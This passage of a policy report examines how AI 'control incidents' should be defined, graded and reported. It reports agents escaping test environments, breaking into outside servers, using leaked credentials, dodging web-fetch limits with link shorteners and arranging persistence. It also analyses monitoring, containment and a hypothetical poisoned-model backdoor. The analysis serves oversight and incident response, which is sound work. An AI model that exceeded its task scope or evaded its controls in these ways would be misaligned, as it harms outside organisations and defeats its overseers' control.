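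Events that occur only in tests are also hard to classify, because a good test tries to provoke bad behaviour. It would make sense to count one as a control incident only if the agent crossed a limit that the tester was relying on. Suppose a tester builds a fake bank on a sealed network, tells an agent to stay out and counts how often it goes in. Each entry breaks an explicit limit, but the fake bank's defences are part of the experiment, so a breach of them is a research result. OpenAI, by contrast, was relying on its test environment to keep its agents off the internet.

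The AISI trial had no technical barrier to the internet. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 was asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and the scope of that task was the main limit on where it could go. The nine runs in which it went beyond that scope affected outsiders, so they would count as incidents even under the narrower reading.

### Near-misses and the risk of a flood

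The agencies define a control near-miss as an occurrence that presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not become one. For example, a monitor might shut down an agent just as it prepares to use a stolen password on an outside server.

Hoefer argues that near-misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident reveals a single failure. Collecting them could show which safeguards catch problems and which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm. Turri points to aviation, where staff can report confidentially and without identifying details. Near-misses may also be easier to admit, since there is no victim who might sue.

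The objection is that recipients would get far more reports than they could read. Many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). That guess covers only actual escapes, and near-misses would presumably be more common. The agencies advise developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". If developers should expect this, a great many ordinary test runs carry a "reasonably foreseeable" risk.

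In a wider search of its transcripts, Anthropic first scanned for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and says it flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed those, and the four known break-ins amounted to one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. Most of the flagged transcripts were probably harmless, so 9.2 million is not an estimate of near-misses. A reporting rule with a similarly crude technical trigger could also bring in a large number of harmless cases.

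The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which requires reports to CISA, does not cover near misses. It uses the definition of an incident in homeland security law but excludes any occurrence that "imminently, but not actually," jeopardises information or systems (U.S. Code, 2024). A legal duty to report every AI near miss would therefore go further than CIRCIA does for attacks on power companies and banks.

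A potential flood of reports is a strong objection to requiring one for every near-miss, but a much weaker objection to collecting any information on near-misses. A developer could send a regular summary of how many attempts each control had stopped, and write individual reports only when the last control was the one that stopped an attempt or when luck prevented the harm. The October document is voluntary, so developers can try this without a change in the law. They would still need a more exact trigger than "reasonably foreseeable". In May, FMF similarly asked governments to define incident reporting "with precision".

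Some of the most valuable warnings count as incidents even without a near-miss category. The 4 July outage, for example, was a control incident under the October definition, although many people would call it a near-miss for the attack on Hugging Face.

### How severe is severe?

NIST, NSA and CISA say that the severity of a control incident may depend on what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems. They add that some of their practices may apply only above a certain severity. They leave severity scores to future work but advise each organisation to set up its own scoring now, so two developers could grade the same event differently.

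This affects which events count at all, because a control incident requires "significant" actions. In some of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In others, it used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. All of these bypassed some control. Running commands on someone else's server seems clearly significant, but one company might consider a shortened link trivial while another considers it an early sign of evasion.

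CIRCIA also has a category of "significant" incidents, but it defines them by their consequences. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides whether an incident is likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public health. For control incidents, "significant" describes the agent's actions, and the developer is the first to judge them. Companies have had to choose their own labels so far. OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "significant security incident", according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, while the Philadelphia police disputed Anthropic's mild description of its October cases.

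A single score would also have to combine damage with loss of control. The 4 July outage did little damage, but agents had compromised a service inside the company that was supposed to contain them. Separate scores would serve both a national cyber agency, which mainly needs to know the damage when deciding whom to help first, and another developer with a similar test environment, which would care more about how the agents got out.

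Frequency also matters. Mythos 5 went outside its task in about a fifth of AISI's runs, which is more worrying than one such run in thousands, even if each run did the same harm. CIRCIA lets the Secretary treat a group of related incidents as one significant incident. A similar rule for AI could group the four Claude break-ins, which all happened in tests built by the same partner.

Finally, the first score will often be wrong. OpenAI's first email about Medicare did not yet mention that its model had retrieved credentials, so any score based on it would have been too low. A developer that expects to be punished for raising a score later has a reason to delay scoring an incident until it is certain, so the scale would need to allow provisional scores and corrections.

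## Security commitments for AI and the cyber standards behind them

Whether an agent's action counts as a control incident depends partly on which limits its operator chose. Most of the limits that governments now recommend come from general cybersecurity standards. Developers' security staff already know these standards, and an agency that receives a report can ask which familiar control failed. But the standards were written mostly with human attackers and ordinary software in mind, and some fit agents better than others.

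### The framework and the incident guide

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of results that an organisation should achieve to manage its cyber risks. NIST first published it in 2014 and issued version 2.0 in February 2024. It has 106 outcomes, which it groups under six functions:

- Govern: leaders set policy, assign responsibility and decide how much risk to accept.
- Identify: the organisation works out what systems and data it has and what threatens them.
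- Protect: it restricts access and hardens its systems.
- Detect: it watches for signs of attack.
- Respond: it contains and investigates an incident.
- Recover: it restores what the incident damaged.

Each outcome has a code. PR.AA-05, for instance, belongs to the Protect function (PR) and its category on identity and access (AA). An outcome specifies what to achieve but not how, so a bank and an AI developer can meet the same one in different ways.

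The companion document is SP 800-61, NIST's guide to handling incidents, which Nelson traces to a 1991 NIST publication. The 2012 version described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. That suited an organisation setting up its first response team. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues), the current version, SP 800-61r3, drops the separate cycle and organises its advice by the framework's outcomes. When NIST (2025) released it that April, it said all six functions "play vital roles in incident response". An organisation prepares by governing, identifying and protecting, and the other three functions cover the incident itself.

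This arrangement suits the incidents of 2026 because much of what went wrong happened before there was an incident to respond to. Someone had connected a test to the internet by mistake, or had decided not to monitor it. Under the newer guide, both are part of incident management.

### How the October practices borrow from them

The ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 follow the same order, in five stages. Two concern preparation, two detection, two response and one recovery, and the last three concern informing others. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Many of the individual recommendations end with a framework code, so readers can trace them to the cyber outcome they came from.

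Least privilege is the rule that a user or program should have only the access its job requires. The agencies tell developers to limit an agent's access to information, systems and tools to what its intended tasks need, and cite PR.AA-05. Under that outcome, an organisation sets access permissions by policy, enforces and reviews them, and applies least privilege throughout. In an ordinary company, a payroll clerk can open the payroll system but not the source code. The clerk's permissions are easy to draw up because the job hardly changes from month to month. An agent on a long task chooses its own steps, and its operator may not know in advance which websites or tools it will need. The principle still applies, but it is harder to say what access is necessary.

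The operator also has to know what the agent can reach. At NIST's workshop in May, Saul (2026), who runs Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, advised organisations to catalogue an AI system's "non-human identities" before an incident. These are the keys, service accounts and tokens that software uses to prove its identity. Such a catalogue would help contain an agent inside the company, but it would not have listed the exposed key that OpenAI's agents used at the Victorian health department, because that key belonged to someone else.

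The shutdown recommendation also draws on an existing cybersecurity standard. The agencies want developers to build ways to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity" and cite RS.MI-01, the outcome that incidents are contained. A response team meets the same outcome when it unplugs an infected laptop. Two other recommendations adapt containment to agents. The first is a policy that sets the response to each defined scenario in advance, with infrastructure to enforce it automatically, which makes sense when an agent can act faster than the person on call. The second is for developers to find and restrict the ways an agent could persist, especially any channel through which it could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. Human intruders also leave themselves a way back in, for example by creating a spare account. But if an agent has arranged for a copy to run elsewhere, stopping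 the original process does not end the incident.

A false alarm that triggers an automatic shutdown can interrupt weeks of training. Saul suggests drawing up a decision tree beforehand that sets out what staff can isolate without breaking a live service, and the consequences of doing nothing. According to CyberScoop, the guidance also recommends that senior executives be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after a briefing on the risks.

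The seventh practice covers the restart. Under the framework, organisations should already check that restored systems are sound before they return to normal. The agencies also ask developers to verify and strengthen an agent's containment before they let it resume. OpenAI's outage on 4 July shows why this is needed, because repairing the damaged service was evidently not enough to contain the agents that had damaged it.

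The fifth practice is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. Under RS.AN-07, the framework's nearest equivalent, an organisation collects data about an incident and preserves its integrity and provenance, so that nobody can later dispute where a log came from or whether someone altered it. For an agent, the evidence also needs to include the transcript, model version, instructions and available tools, because a network log can show that a machine contacted a server but rarely shows why.

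Evidence about agents is also harder to recreate. An analyst can usually run a malicious file again and see much the same behavior. The agencies note that agents are nondeterministic, meaning that the same agent may act differently each time it is given the same task, so the original record may be the only one. In August, Anthropic found its January break-in because it still had the transcripts. But keeping hundreds of millions of transcripts is expensive, and those from ordinary use may contain customers' private data, so companies have good reasons to delete them.

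Developers also need a way to review the records. CyberScoop reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests because there is too much data for people to review. The guidance warns against relying on AI alone for this. Its fourth practice is for developers to validate and secure the monitors, much as a security team protects its logs from intruders who might erase them.

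Only one recommendation in the first practice doesn't refer to an existing standard. It is that developers should give agents clear instructions on the scope of the task and any "bounds, restrictions, or rules of engagement". The term "rules of engagement" comes from penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its network and agrees with them in writing what is off limits. A human tester who ignores the agreement risks being sued and losing their career, but an agent faces neither risk, so the instruction is only as effective as the model's training makes it. Access controls and network rules don't depend on the agent following instructions.

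### What NIST still plans to write

Before the summer's incidents, NIST was already adapting the framework to AI. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. A profile takes the framework's general outcomes and says which matter most in a particular setting. This one covers three:

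- Secure: protecting the components of AI systems.
- Defend: using AI to improve an organisation's cyber defences.
- Thwart: resisting attackers who use AI.

The draft goes through the framework function by function and lists the considerations for the three areas side by side. NIST asked reviewers whether this layout was useful and where existing practice fell short, and took comments until 30 January 2026. NIST is also developing "overlays", which adapt SP 800-53, its detailed catalogue of security controls, to AI systems. The framework would then define an outcome, the profile would give its priority, and the overlay would specify a control to put in place.

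The draft's three areas cover AI as something to protect, as a tool for defenders and as a weapon for attackers. A defender's own agent that goes beyond its task does not fit neatly into any of them. Measures under "Secure", such as restricting what an AI system can reach, would still help contain such an agent. But an organisation that used the three headings to plan for incidents could easily overlook this kind, which dominated 2026.

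The workshop on 14 May 2026 covered incident response. NIST had invited people to discuss "a new class of incidents", and more than 400 participants from government, industry and academia took part. In his abstract for the programme (NIST, 2026), Saul argued that organisations were deploying AI faster than they were updating their response plans. He thought each phase of NIST's incident response guide, SP 800-61, needed rethinking when the asset under attack is a model, a training pipeline or an autonomous agent. His abstract describes the guide by its four older phases, a year after NIST had replaced them, which suggests that practitioners' thinking changes slowly after a new edition.

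NIST published its workshop report, IR 8621, in November. NIST says its future work includes updating SP 800-61, exploring new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents, and addressing monitoring and evidence collection. The announcement gives no date for the revision, and the last one came 13 years after its predecessor. Until then, the October practices provide guidance, at least for training and testing.

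A revision would probably have effects well beyond NIST, because other organisations build on its guide. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), an industry framework from March, aligns its advice with SP 800-61r3 in one section and divides responsibilities between an AI system's providers and its users in another. If NIST changes the guide to cover agents that act without instructions, organisations that publish documents like this one will have a reason to update them.

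### Promises in Seoul and Washington

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. The security provisions focused on theft. The companies agreed to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against disloyal insiders to protect unreleased model weights. Securing the weights would not necessarily stop a company's agents from breaking into someone else's network. The companies also agreed to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, and to work towards sharing information.

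The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, directly addresses that danger. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino connects the accord's language on hacking with earlier disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI about models that had reached beyond a test. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in Seoul, did not sign the accord.

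The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

- Controls inside the company monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), and should ensure that it does not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
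- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these and sees that the company acts on them.

Banks and listed companies use a similar structure for financial risk. The structure settles who checks whom, but the accord, as Mascellino describes it, leaves most of the technical detail to the companies. The October practices, which came out about two weeks later, could supply some of that detail. For example, an auditor could apply the recommendation on least privilege by comparing an agent's permissions with its task. However, companies are not required to be audited against the practices.

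The external layer also depends on finding suitable auditors. CyberScoop reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a small group of little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established cybersecurity firms. Outside evaluators can also make security mistakes. The Claude and Gemini break-ins involved faulty test environments that an audit of only the developer's own systems would have missed.

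The accord has very little enforcement behind it. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump told reporters it was "morally binding". Breaking the promise is not in itself an offence, though a signatory that falsely advertised its compliance might face a deception case under US consumer law. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls this reference vague and says the accord formalises self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start", whereas the president's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised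 the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

For now, the main pressure on signatories is probably reputational. This pressure works only if outsiders learn when a company falls short, but the accord's four layers all report to the company's own management and board.

### Requirements in the EU and Britain

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets security requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 15, providers will have to make these systems resilient against outsiders who try to exploit weaknesses to alter the systems' use, outputs or performance. The article lists several attacks particular to AI, including poisoning training data, tampering with pre-trained components, and crafting inputs to make a model err. The underlying duty is to protect a system's integrity and confidentiality,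 as in conventional cybersecurity.

Some providers will be able to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act through a law written for products in general. The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks. Under its Article 12, a high-risk AI system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if the product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities as that Act requires, and the declaration of conformity shows that the product achieves the level of protection Article 15 calls for. The last condition prevents a manufacturer from securing the software around a model while ignoring its training data. Article 12 does not cover Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements. Neither the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements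 nor Article 15's apply yet.

Article 55 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, matters more to the large AI developers. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's class for the most capable models, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act does not define "adequate", but its preamble mentions theft, leaks and unauthorised access, and suggests ordinary remedies such as access controls on weights and servers. Complying with the Cyber Resilience Act does not establish compliance with Article 55.

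Companies can demonstrate compliance by signing a more detailed code of practice. Signatories commit to protecting models against insiders, and the code counts a model that copies its own weights out of the company as an insider threat. Security teams have long planned for trusted employees who turn against the company, so the code could add this new danger to an existing category. This commitment concerns the security of the weights. An agent that breaks into another organisation while its weights stay in place falls under the provider's separate duty in Article 55 to assess and reduce systemic risks.

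In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI, with 13 principles that run from design to the disposal of old models and data. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification (TS 104 223) that April and later into a European standard (EN 304 223). Several provisions closely match the American practices. Under the code, an AI system that interacts with other systems should have only the permissions it needs to function. Developers should keep separate environments for development, enforce the separation with technical controls, and prepare and test an incident plan.

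A company that follows ETSI's standard can show customers in any country that it has taken basic security measures, but it cannot rely on the standard alone to prove compliance with the AI Act. The European Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for that purpose.

### Could existing standards have prevented the failures?

If the relevant standards already existed, developers may have failed to follow them. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that faulty testing environments caused the summer's failures, not models outsmarting their developers, and that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented them. On this view, it hardly matters whether the newest models are as powerful as their developers say.

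The agencies put more emphasis on what is new. NSA says control incidents pose "unique and growing challenges". The October document says the incidents do show the importance of traditional cybersecurity, but that agents raise additional considerations because they act autonomously, behave unpredictably and have advanced hacking skills.

The table compares the main cases with controls that already existed. The last column is a judgement about what each control would probably have done.

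| Case | Weak point | Existing control | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, four break-ins | A configuration error connected the tests to the internet | Separate the network and check it before the test | Prevents all four |
| Gemini, three companies | The model had internet access by mistake | The same | Prevents them |
| Claude Mythos 5 at AISI | AISI left internet access on deliberately | A list of permitted addresses | Prevents most or all of the harm to outsiders |
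| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | The agents escaped an environment meant to have no internet access | Stronger separation, and monitoring during the test | May prevent it, or catch it early |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | An agent with web access exploited a flaw in a government service | A list of permitted addresses, and a monitored gateway | Uncertain, since the task needed Medicare data |
| Claude, police tip | The agent submitted a form on a public website | A gateway that blocks form submissions | Prevents it, but also blocks many legitimate tasks |

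Thallam is clearly right about the first two cases and largely right about AISI's. None of them required a clever escape, because a way out already existed. CyberScoop adds that cybersecurity experts found technical controls and outside monitoring lacking in the summer's test environments. Basu also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is correct, part of the failure falls under the framework's Govern function and can be explained without a new theory of agents.

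The Hugging Face breach is harder to assign. OpenAI had attempted the standard precaution of cutting the agents off from the internet, but it had not run the monitoring it used on its public products, and the outage on 4 July had given it a warning. A skilled human team might have escaped from the same environment, but companies seldom confine such a team inside their own network and have it work on attacks. The agencies' advice to assume that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations applies here, because a small error that might go unnoticed for years on an ordinary server can matter within hours when a capable agent is searching for a way out.

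The Medicare case gives the agencies their best support. The agent had an innocent research task that required web access, so it could not have done the task in a sealed test environment. A list of permitted addresses might well have included the Medicare service, because the agent was looking for Medicare figures. The operator needed to let the agent read the website while preventing it from breaking in. A monitored gateway can detect some known attacks, but a new method may look like normal traffic. This difficulty rarely arises with standards for human staff, because an employer can usually trust researchers not to hack the sites they visit.

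Thallam proposes that Congress could require developers to report incidents. This would address the problem better than another set of standards, since a company that ignores the existing ones might ignore new ones too. A report on the Claude break-ins could be short, because once other developers knew which network control was missing, they would know most of what they needed to fix. For the Medicare break-in, they would also need the agent's instructions and transcript to see when ordinary research turned into an intrusion.

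## Government channels for voluntary reports

Since January 2025, CISA has had a procedure for voluntary reports about AI systems through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership in which CISA works with companies, other US agencies and foreign governments to plan for and respond to attacks. The procedure suits reports of an attack on a model fairly well. A developer whose agent had broken into someone else's network could also use it, but would have to leave part of the form blank and volunteer the most useful facts.

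### The JCDC playbook

The procedure grew out of two tabletop exercises in 2024, in which about 150 participants talked through what they would do at each step of an invented incident. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the aims included examining how companies respond to an AI incident that unfolds in several stages and what information companies and governments need to share as it does. In the second exercise, AI companies and infrastructure operators that were adopting AI tested a draft of the playbook.

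An exercise like this can show whether a form is usable. It provides much less evidence about whether a company will send the form after a real incident, which, unlike an invented one, could lead to a lawsuit.

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) covers routine exchanges about threats and trends as well as reports of specific incidents and flaws. It imposes no duties, but urges partners to share "early and often" because security problems in AI systems and their root causes are hard to identify. OpenAI did not follow this advice after the Medicare break-in.

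The playbook has a narrower scope than its title suggests. CISA excludes fairness and ethics, as well as "AI safety topics", by which it means risks to human life, health, property or the environment. It tells companies to handle those safety topics through their own procedures. A stolen model is therefore clearly in scope, but an agent that damages a factory's machinery may be partly out of scope, even if it broke into a computer to do so.

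For incidents and flaws, CISA provides a checklist with nine headings. The table gives a selection of what it requests under each.

| Heading | What CISA wants to know |
|---|---|
| Description | Whether this is an incident, an attempted attack, scanning or a flaw; whether the sender saw it first-hand; how sure the sender is |
| First detection | How the attacker got in, how the sender noticed, addresses and file hashes, dates and times |
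| System and network flaws | Known flaws that attackers are using, and flaws that worry the sender even without evidence of use |
| Affected AI systems | The model's name, version, task, architecture, source and training data; any agent platforms and software libraries in use |
| Users or victims | Sector, location and number of people affected; what information was lost; severity from negligible to severe; outside systems the model might have reached |
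| Broader impacts | Spread to other systems, stolen data, effects on suppliers and critical infrastructure |
| Mitigations | What the sender has done so far, such as returning to an earlier version of the model |
| Attribution | The attacker's identity, tools, techniques and attempts to cover their tracks |
| Technical data | The hostile prompt and the model's response; overlap with earlier attacks; whether any of it is new |

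A JCDC partner can email the completed checklist or use CISA's encrypted web form. If it uses the web form, it should also email a JCDC representative. Companies outside the partnership can write to the same JCDC address. CISA also accepts incomplete reports. Unpublished working demonstrations of how to exploit a flaw should instead go through CISA's page for reporting vulnerabilities.

CISA first sorts the report by urgency. Analysts then check it, combine it with information from other sources and remove identifying details. The Traffic Light Protocol label determines who else may see the result. Possible recipients include companies, state and local authorities and foreign partners. CISA may then warn other organisations, notify victims, publish an advisory, or work with partners against the servers an attacker uses.

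A company that voluntarily reports an attack to CISA may receive new ways to detect it, an intelligence report or an offer of direct help. CISA bases its response on the threat, so the company cannot know in advance which it will receive.

### A poisoned model

Suppose a company trains a model that banks use to catch fraudulent payments. During a test, an engineer notices that the model approves any payment whose reference line contains one odd phrase. The company traces the fault to a public dataset, where someone has added thousands of fake transactions that contain the phrase and are labeled "honest".

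The company can fill in most of the checklist on the first day. It knows when and from which address it downloaded the dataset, and it can compute the file's hash. It can name the model and version, count the banks that use it, and report that it has gone back to an earlier version. Under technical data it gives the phrase and the model's response. It doesn't know who did this, but it can classify the technique with MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which the checklist mentions.

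If the company labels the whole report amber, CISA can share it only with its own staff and with clients who need it, which may leave out other developers that downloaded the same data. If the company labels it all green, a wide professional community learns which banks had a faulty fraud detector. A sensible company would split the report. It could label the dataset's address, the hash and the phrase green, and the banks' names and the model's details amber+strict.

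CISA could then look for other reports that mention the dataset, contact the site that hosts it and warn competing developers. A second developer might have found a different phrase in the same data. If the first company's engineers heard this from CISA, they would look for more. They would be unlikely to find out otherwise, because competitors don't normally discuss their training data with each other.

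The hash would be the least useful part of the warning. It identifies one exact file, so a saboteur who changes a single transaction and reposts the dataset produces a new hash. The phrase would stay useful a little longer. The method of adding mislabelled examples that share a trigger would stay useful longest, because other developers can test for that without knowing the phrase.

### The same form after a control incident

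Now suppose another developer asks an agent to compare the prices of industrial pumps, using only public sources. The agent finds a password that a supplier accidentally left in a public code repository, logs in to the supplier's database and copies its unpublished prices. This is a control incident because nobody told the agent to do it, and it is also an ordinary cybersecurity incident for the supplier. The table shows the results of applying the checklist to the two invented cases.

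| Heading | Poisoned fraud model | Agent in the supplier's database |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Fits | Awkward: the event is confirmed, but nobody acted maliciously |
| First detection | Fits | Partly: the developer found it in a transcript, and the intruding address is its own |
| System and network flaws | Fits poorly, since no software flaw was involved | Partly: the flaw is the supplier's exposed password |
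| Affected AI systems | Fits | Fits, though "affected" is the wrong word for the system that did it |
| Users or victims | Fits | Fits well, especially the entry on outside systems the model could reach |
| Broader impacts | Fits | Fits |
| Mitigations | Fits | Fits |
| Attribution | Fits, though mostly unknown | Does not fit |
| Technical data | Fits | Partly: there is no hostile prompt, and the operator's own instructions matter instead |

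The problems start with the first heading, where CISA asks whether the information is confirmed to relate to malicious activity or is still only suspicious. The developer has confirmed what happened, but no one acted maliciously. Ticking "confirmed" may lead an analyst to start looking for a criminal, while ticking "unconfirmed" may leave the report waiting behind more certain ones.

Attribution entries are a poor fit when a developer reports an incident caused by its own AI agent. The developer already knows who was responsible, and completing the entries on the attacker's tools and patterns would mean describing its own product. Some of that description might still help. For example, if the agent deleted a log, other developers would want to know, and the developer could report it in the entry on attempts to cover tracks.

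The checklist's gaps matter more than its awkward entries. It has no heading for the agent's task, the limits on the agent, or the control that should have stopped it. The developer would also need to say whether the agent did the same in other runs, whether it is still running anywhere, and whether the supplier knows. One extra heading for the operator's instructions and controls would cover most of this. Developers could already add that heading themselves, since CISA accepts information that doesn't match the checklist. But if every developer invents its own heading, analysts will find it harder to compare reports and notice that several agents have escaped in the same way.

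CISA's responses to a report also only partly suit AI incidents. There is no hostile infrastructure to take down, but identifying and notifying victims would be useful because a developer may know only a machine's internet address, not who owns it. A message from a national agency is also more likely to reach the right person than one from a stranger.

CISA can share reports with foreign partners, and it had already worked with the Australian cyber centre on the 2023 warning about LockBit. The JCDC form would have been a poor fit for the Medicare break-in, but the people who handle it knew whom to contact in Australia. If OpenAI had reported the break-in to CISA as soon as its security team documented it, the Australian Signals Directorate might have heard about a month earlier than it did.

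### A sharing centre for AI

The playbook gives developers a way to talk to the government, but the government also wants them to have a forum of their own. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to promote "the sharing of AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure sectors, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CISA, was to set it up with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber director.

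The AI centre would be the first information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for a technology rather than an industry. A bank, a hospital and a water company can all use the same model, and a flaw in it would concern all of them, but each existing centre covers only one industry. Cybersecurity Dive expects the centre to let AI companies compare threats and brief the government, which could then warn businesses about threats such as autonomous malware or weaknesses in models.

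By February 2026, the plan was at the memo stage. Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, told reporters that the memo was "pre-decisional", contained a couple of options and had no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Two problems seem to have delayed the plan. The administration had not decided how government and industry would divide the leadership, and it did not want to duplicate groups that companies already ran. AI developers already had an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum. Andersen also worried that companies would dislike the official centre and later build a parallel one.

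Those concerns are reasonable, because an ISAC depends on what its members choose to send. Companies may share less with a government-led body if they see it as a regulator. If the companies lead, a federal agency may not learn about a serious incident until they have agreed on what to tell it. Still, seven months is a long time to discuss a body whose first task would be to set up calls and a mailing list. The name is also a problem, because a private body already calls itself AI-ISAC and companies could easily confuse the two.

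IT-ISAC, the sharing centre for the information technology industry, thinks the government should not create a new centre for AI. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, its response to the Action Plan, argues that AI is "just one of many tools in an attacker's arsenal". Attackers also use phishing and custom malware, and nobody has founded an ISAC for either. An ISAC's job is to look at all the threats its members face and tell them which to deal with first, but a body that sees only AI threats can't do that.

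IT-ISAC also points out that existing centres share information on AI threats among their members and with each other through the National Council of ISACs, and that they know how a threat affects their own industry. Federal agencies can already send any intelligence they have about AI threats through these centres. IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre might compete with it for members and attention, but its argument doesn't depend on that interest.

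This argument is most convincing when a criminal uses AI against an ordinary company. A bank that receives a fake voice message from its chief executive needs the same help whether software or a human impersonator produced the voice, and the banks' own ISAC can provide that help.

The argument is weaker for attacks on models. In the invented poisoning case, the banks' centre would hear about odd payments that had slipped through, but the cause was in a dataset that only the developer and its competitors had reason to examine. Some forum therefore has to include the people who train models. This doesn't prove that a new organisation is needed, because IT-ISAC could bring those companies together in one of its special interest groups.

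Neither side of this debate addresses control incidents. The Action Plan refers to threats to security, and IT-ISAC to threat actors and their methods, so a developer that wants to warn others about its own agent has no obvious place in either. A centre that admitted only large developers would also exclude the outside firms that built the faulty tests behind the Claude and Gemini break-ins. Evaluation firms can be small, so the centre would need to let them join cheaply or accept reports from non-members, as JCDC does.

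### ANCHOR-CI

Companies also need a place to debate with the government how reporting should work. From 2006 they did much of this through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), a framework for meetings between officials and infrastructure operators. The Trump administration has since abolished it, and an archive note on CISA's *Federal Register* (2023) page dates the termination notice to 12 March 2025.

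DHS announced the replacement on 1 July 2026, almost 16 months later. It is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience—Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. Smart Cities Dive describes it as an umbrella for a group of advisory councils whose members come from infrastructure operators, government and organisations directly responsible for security. CISA manages it and appoints the members, CyberScoop reports. There are four types of council, which HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure* lists:

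- Sector councils each cover one of the industries that the government designates as critical infrastructure.
- Cross-sector councils deal with problems that several of those industries share.
- Industry councils are the third type.
- Regional councils bring in state and local interests.

The councils give group advice to the Secretary of Homeland Security through CISA's director, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *DHS* (2026), a summary of the official notice. They also review current threats, discuss possible weaknesses and recommend improvements. Councils are poorly suited to receiving incident reports, which need a reader within hours, but they are better suited to deciding what the reports should contain. For instance, a council could recommend that CISA add the missing heading on an agent's instructions and controls.

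It is less clear which council AI developers belong in. Their models run in many sectors, which suggests a cross-sector or industry council. Andersen said in February that he wanted the new framework to include operators who had no clear place under the old one, and that CISA would be able to convene working groups on single topics, such as undersea cables or the security of industrial control systems. AI control incidents could be another such topic. How frankly companies speak in that group would depend partly on their legal protection.

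ANCHOR-CI was created only eight days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face, and CISA was still setting it up on 10 September. That day, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency was about to hire roughly 250 people to rebuild core teams. The staff shortage also affects the JCDC channel. A report about an AI agent takes longer to assess than a list of bad addresses, because someone has to read the transcript and understand the test, and an agency short of analysts will probably do that late or not at all.

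### Affected parties, government and the public

In October 2026 the government gave developers advice written for control incidents. The last three of the ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA form a stage called "Report", and their titles are:

- Practice 8: "Coordinate with Affected Parties"
- Practice 9: "Notify Government"
- Practice 10: "Share Information Publicly"

Voluntary reports come last in the agencies' list of practices, after recovery, but a developer needn't finish repairs before reporting, because the agencies want organisations to consult and apply the practices throughout an incident. They also advise developers to agree beforehand on the criteria for an incident and to rehearse detection, recovery and reporting in drills. A company that has practised contacting a victim is less likely to send its first message to a public inbox.

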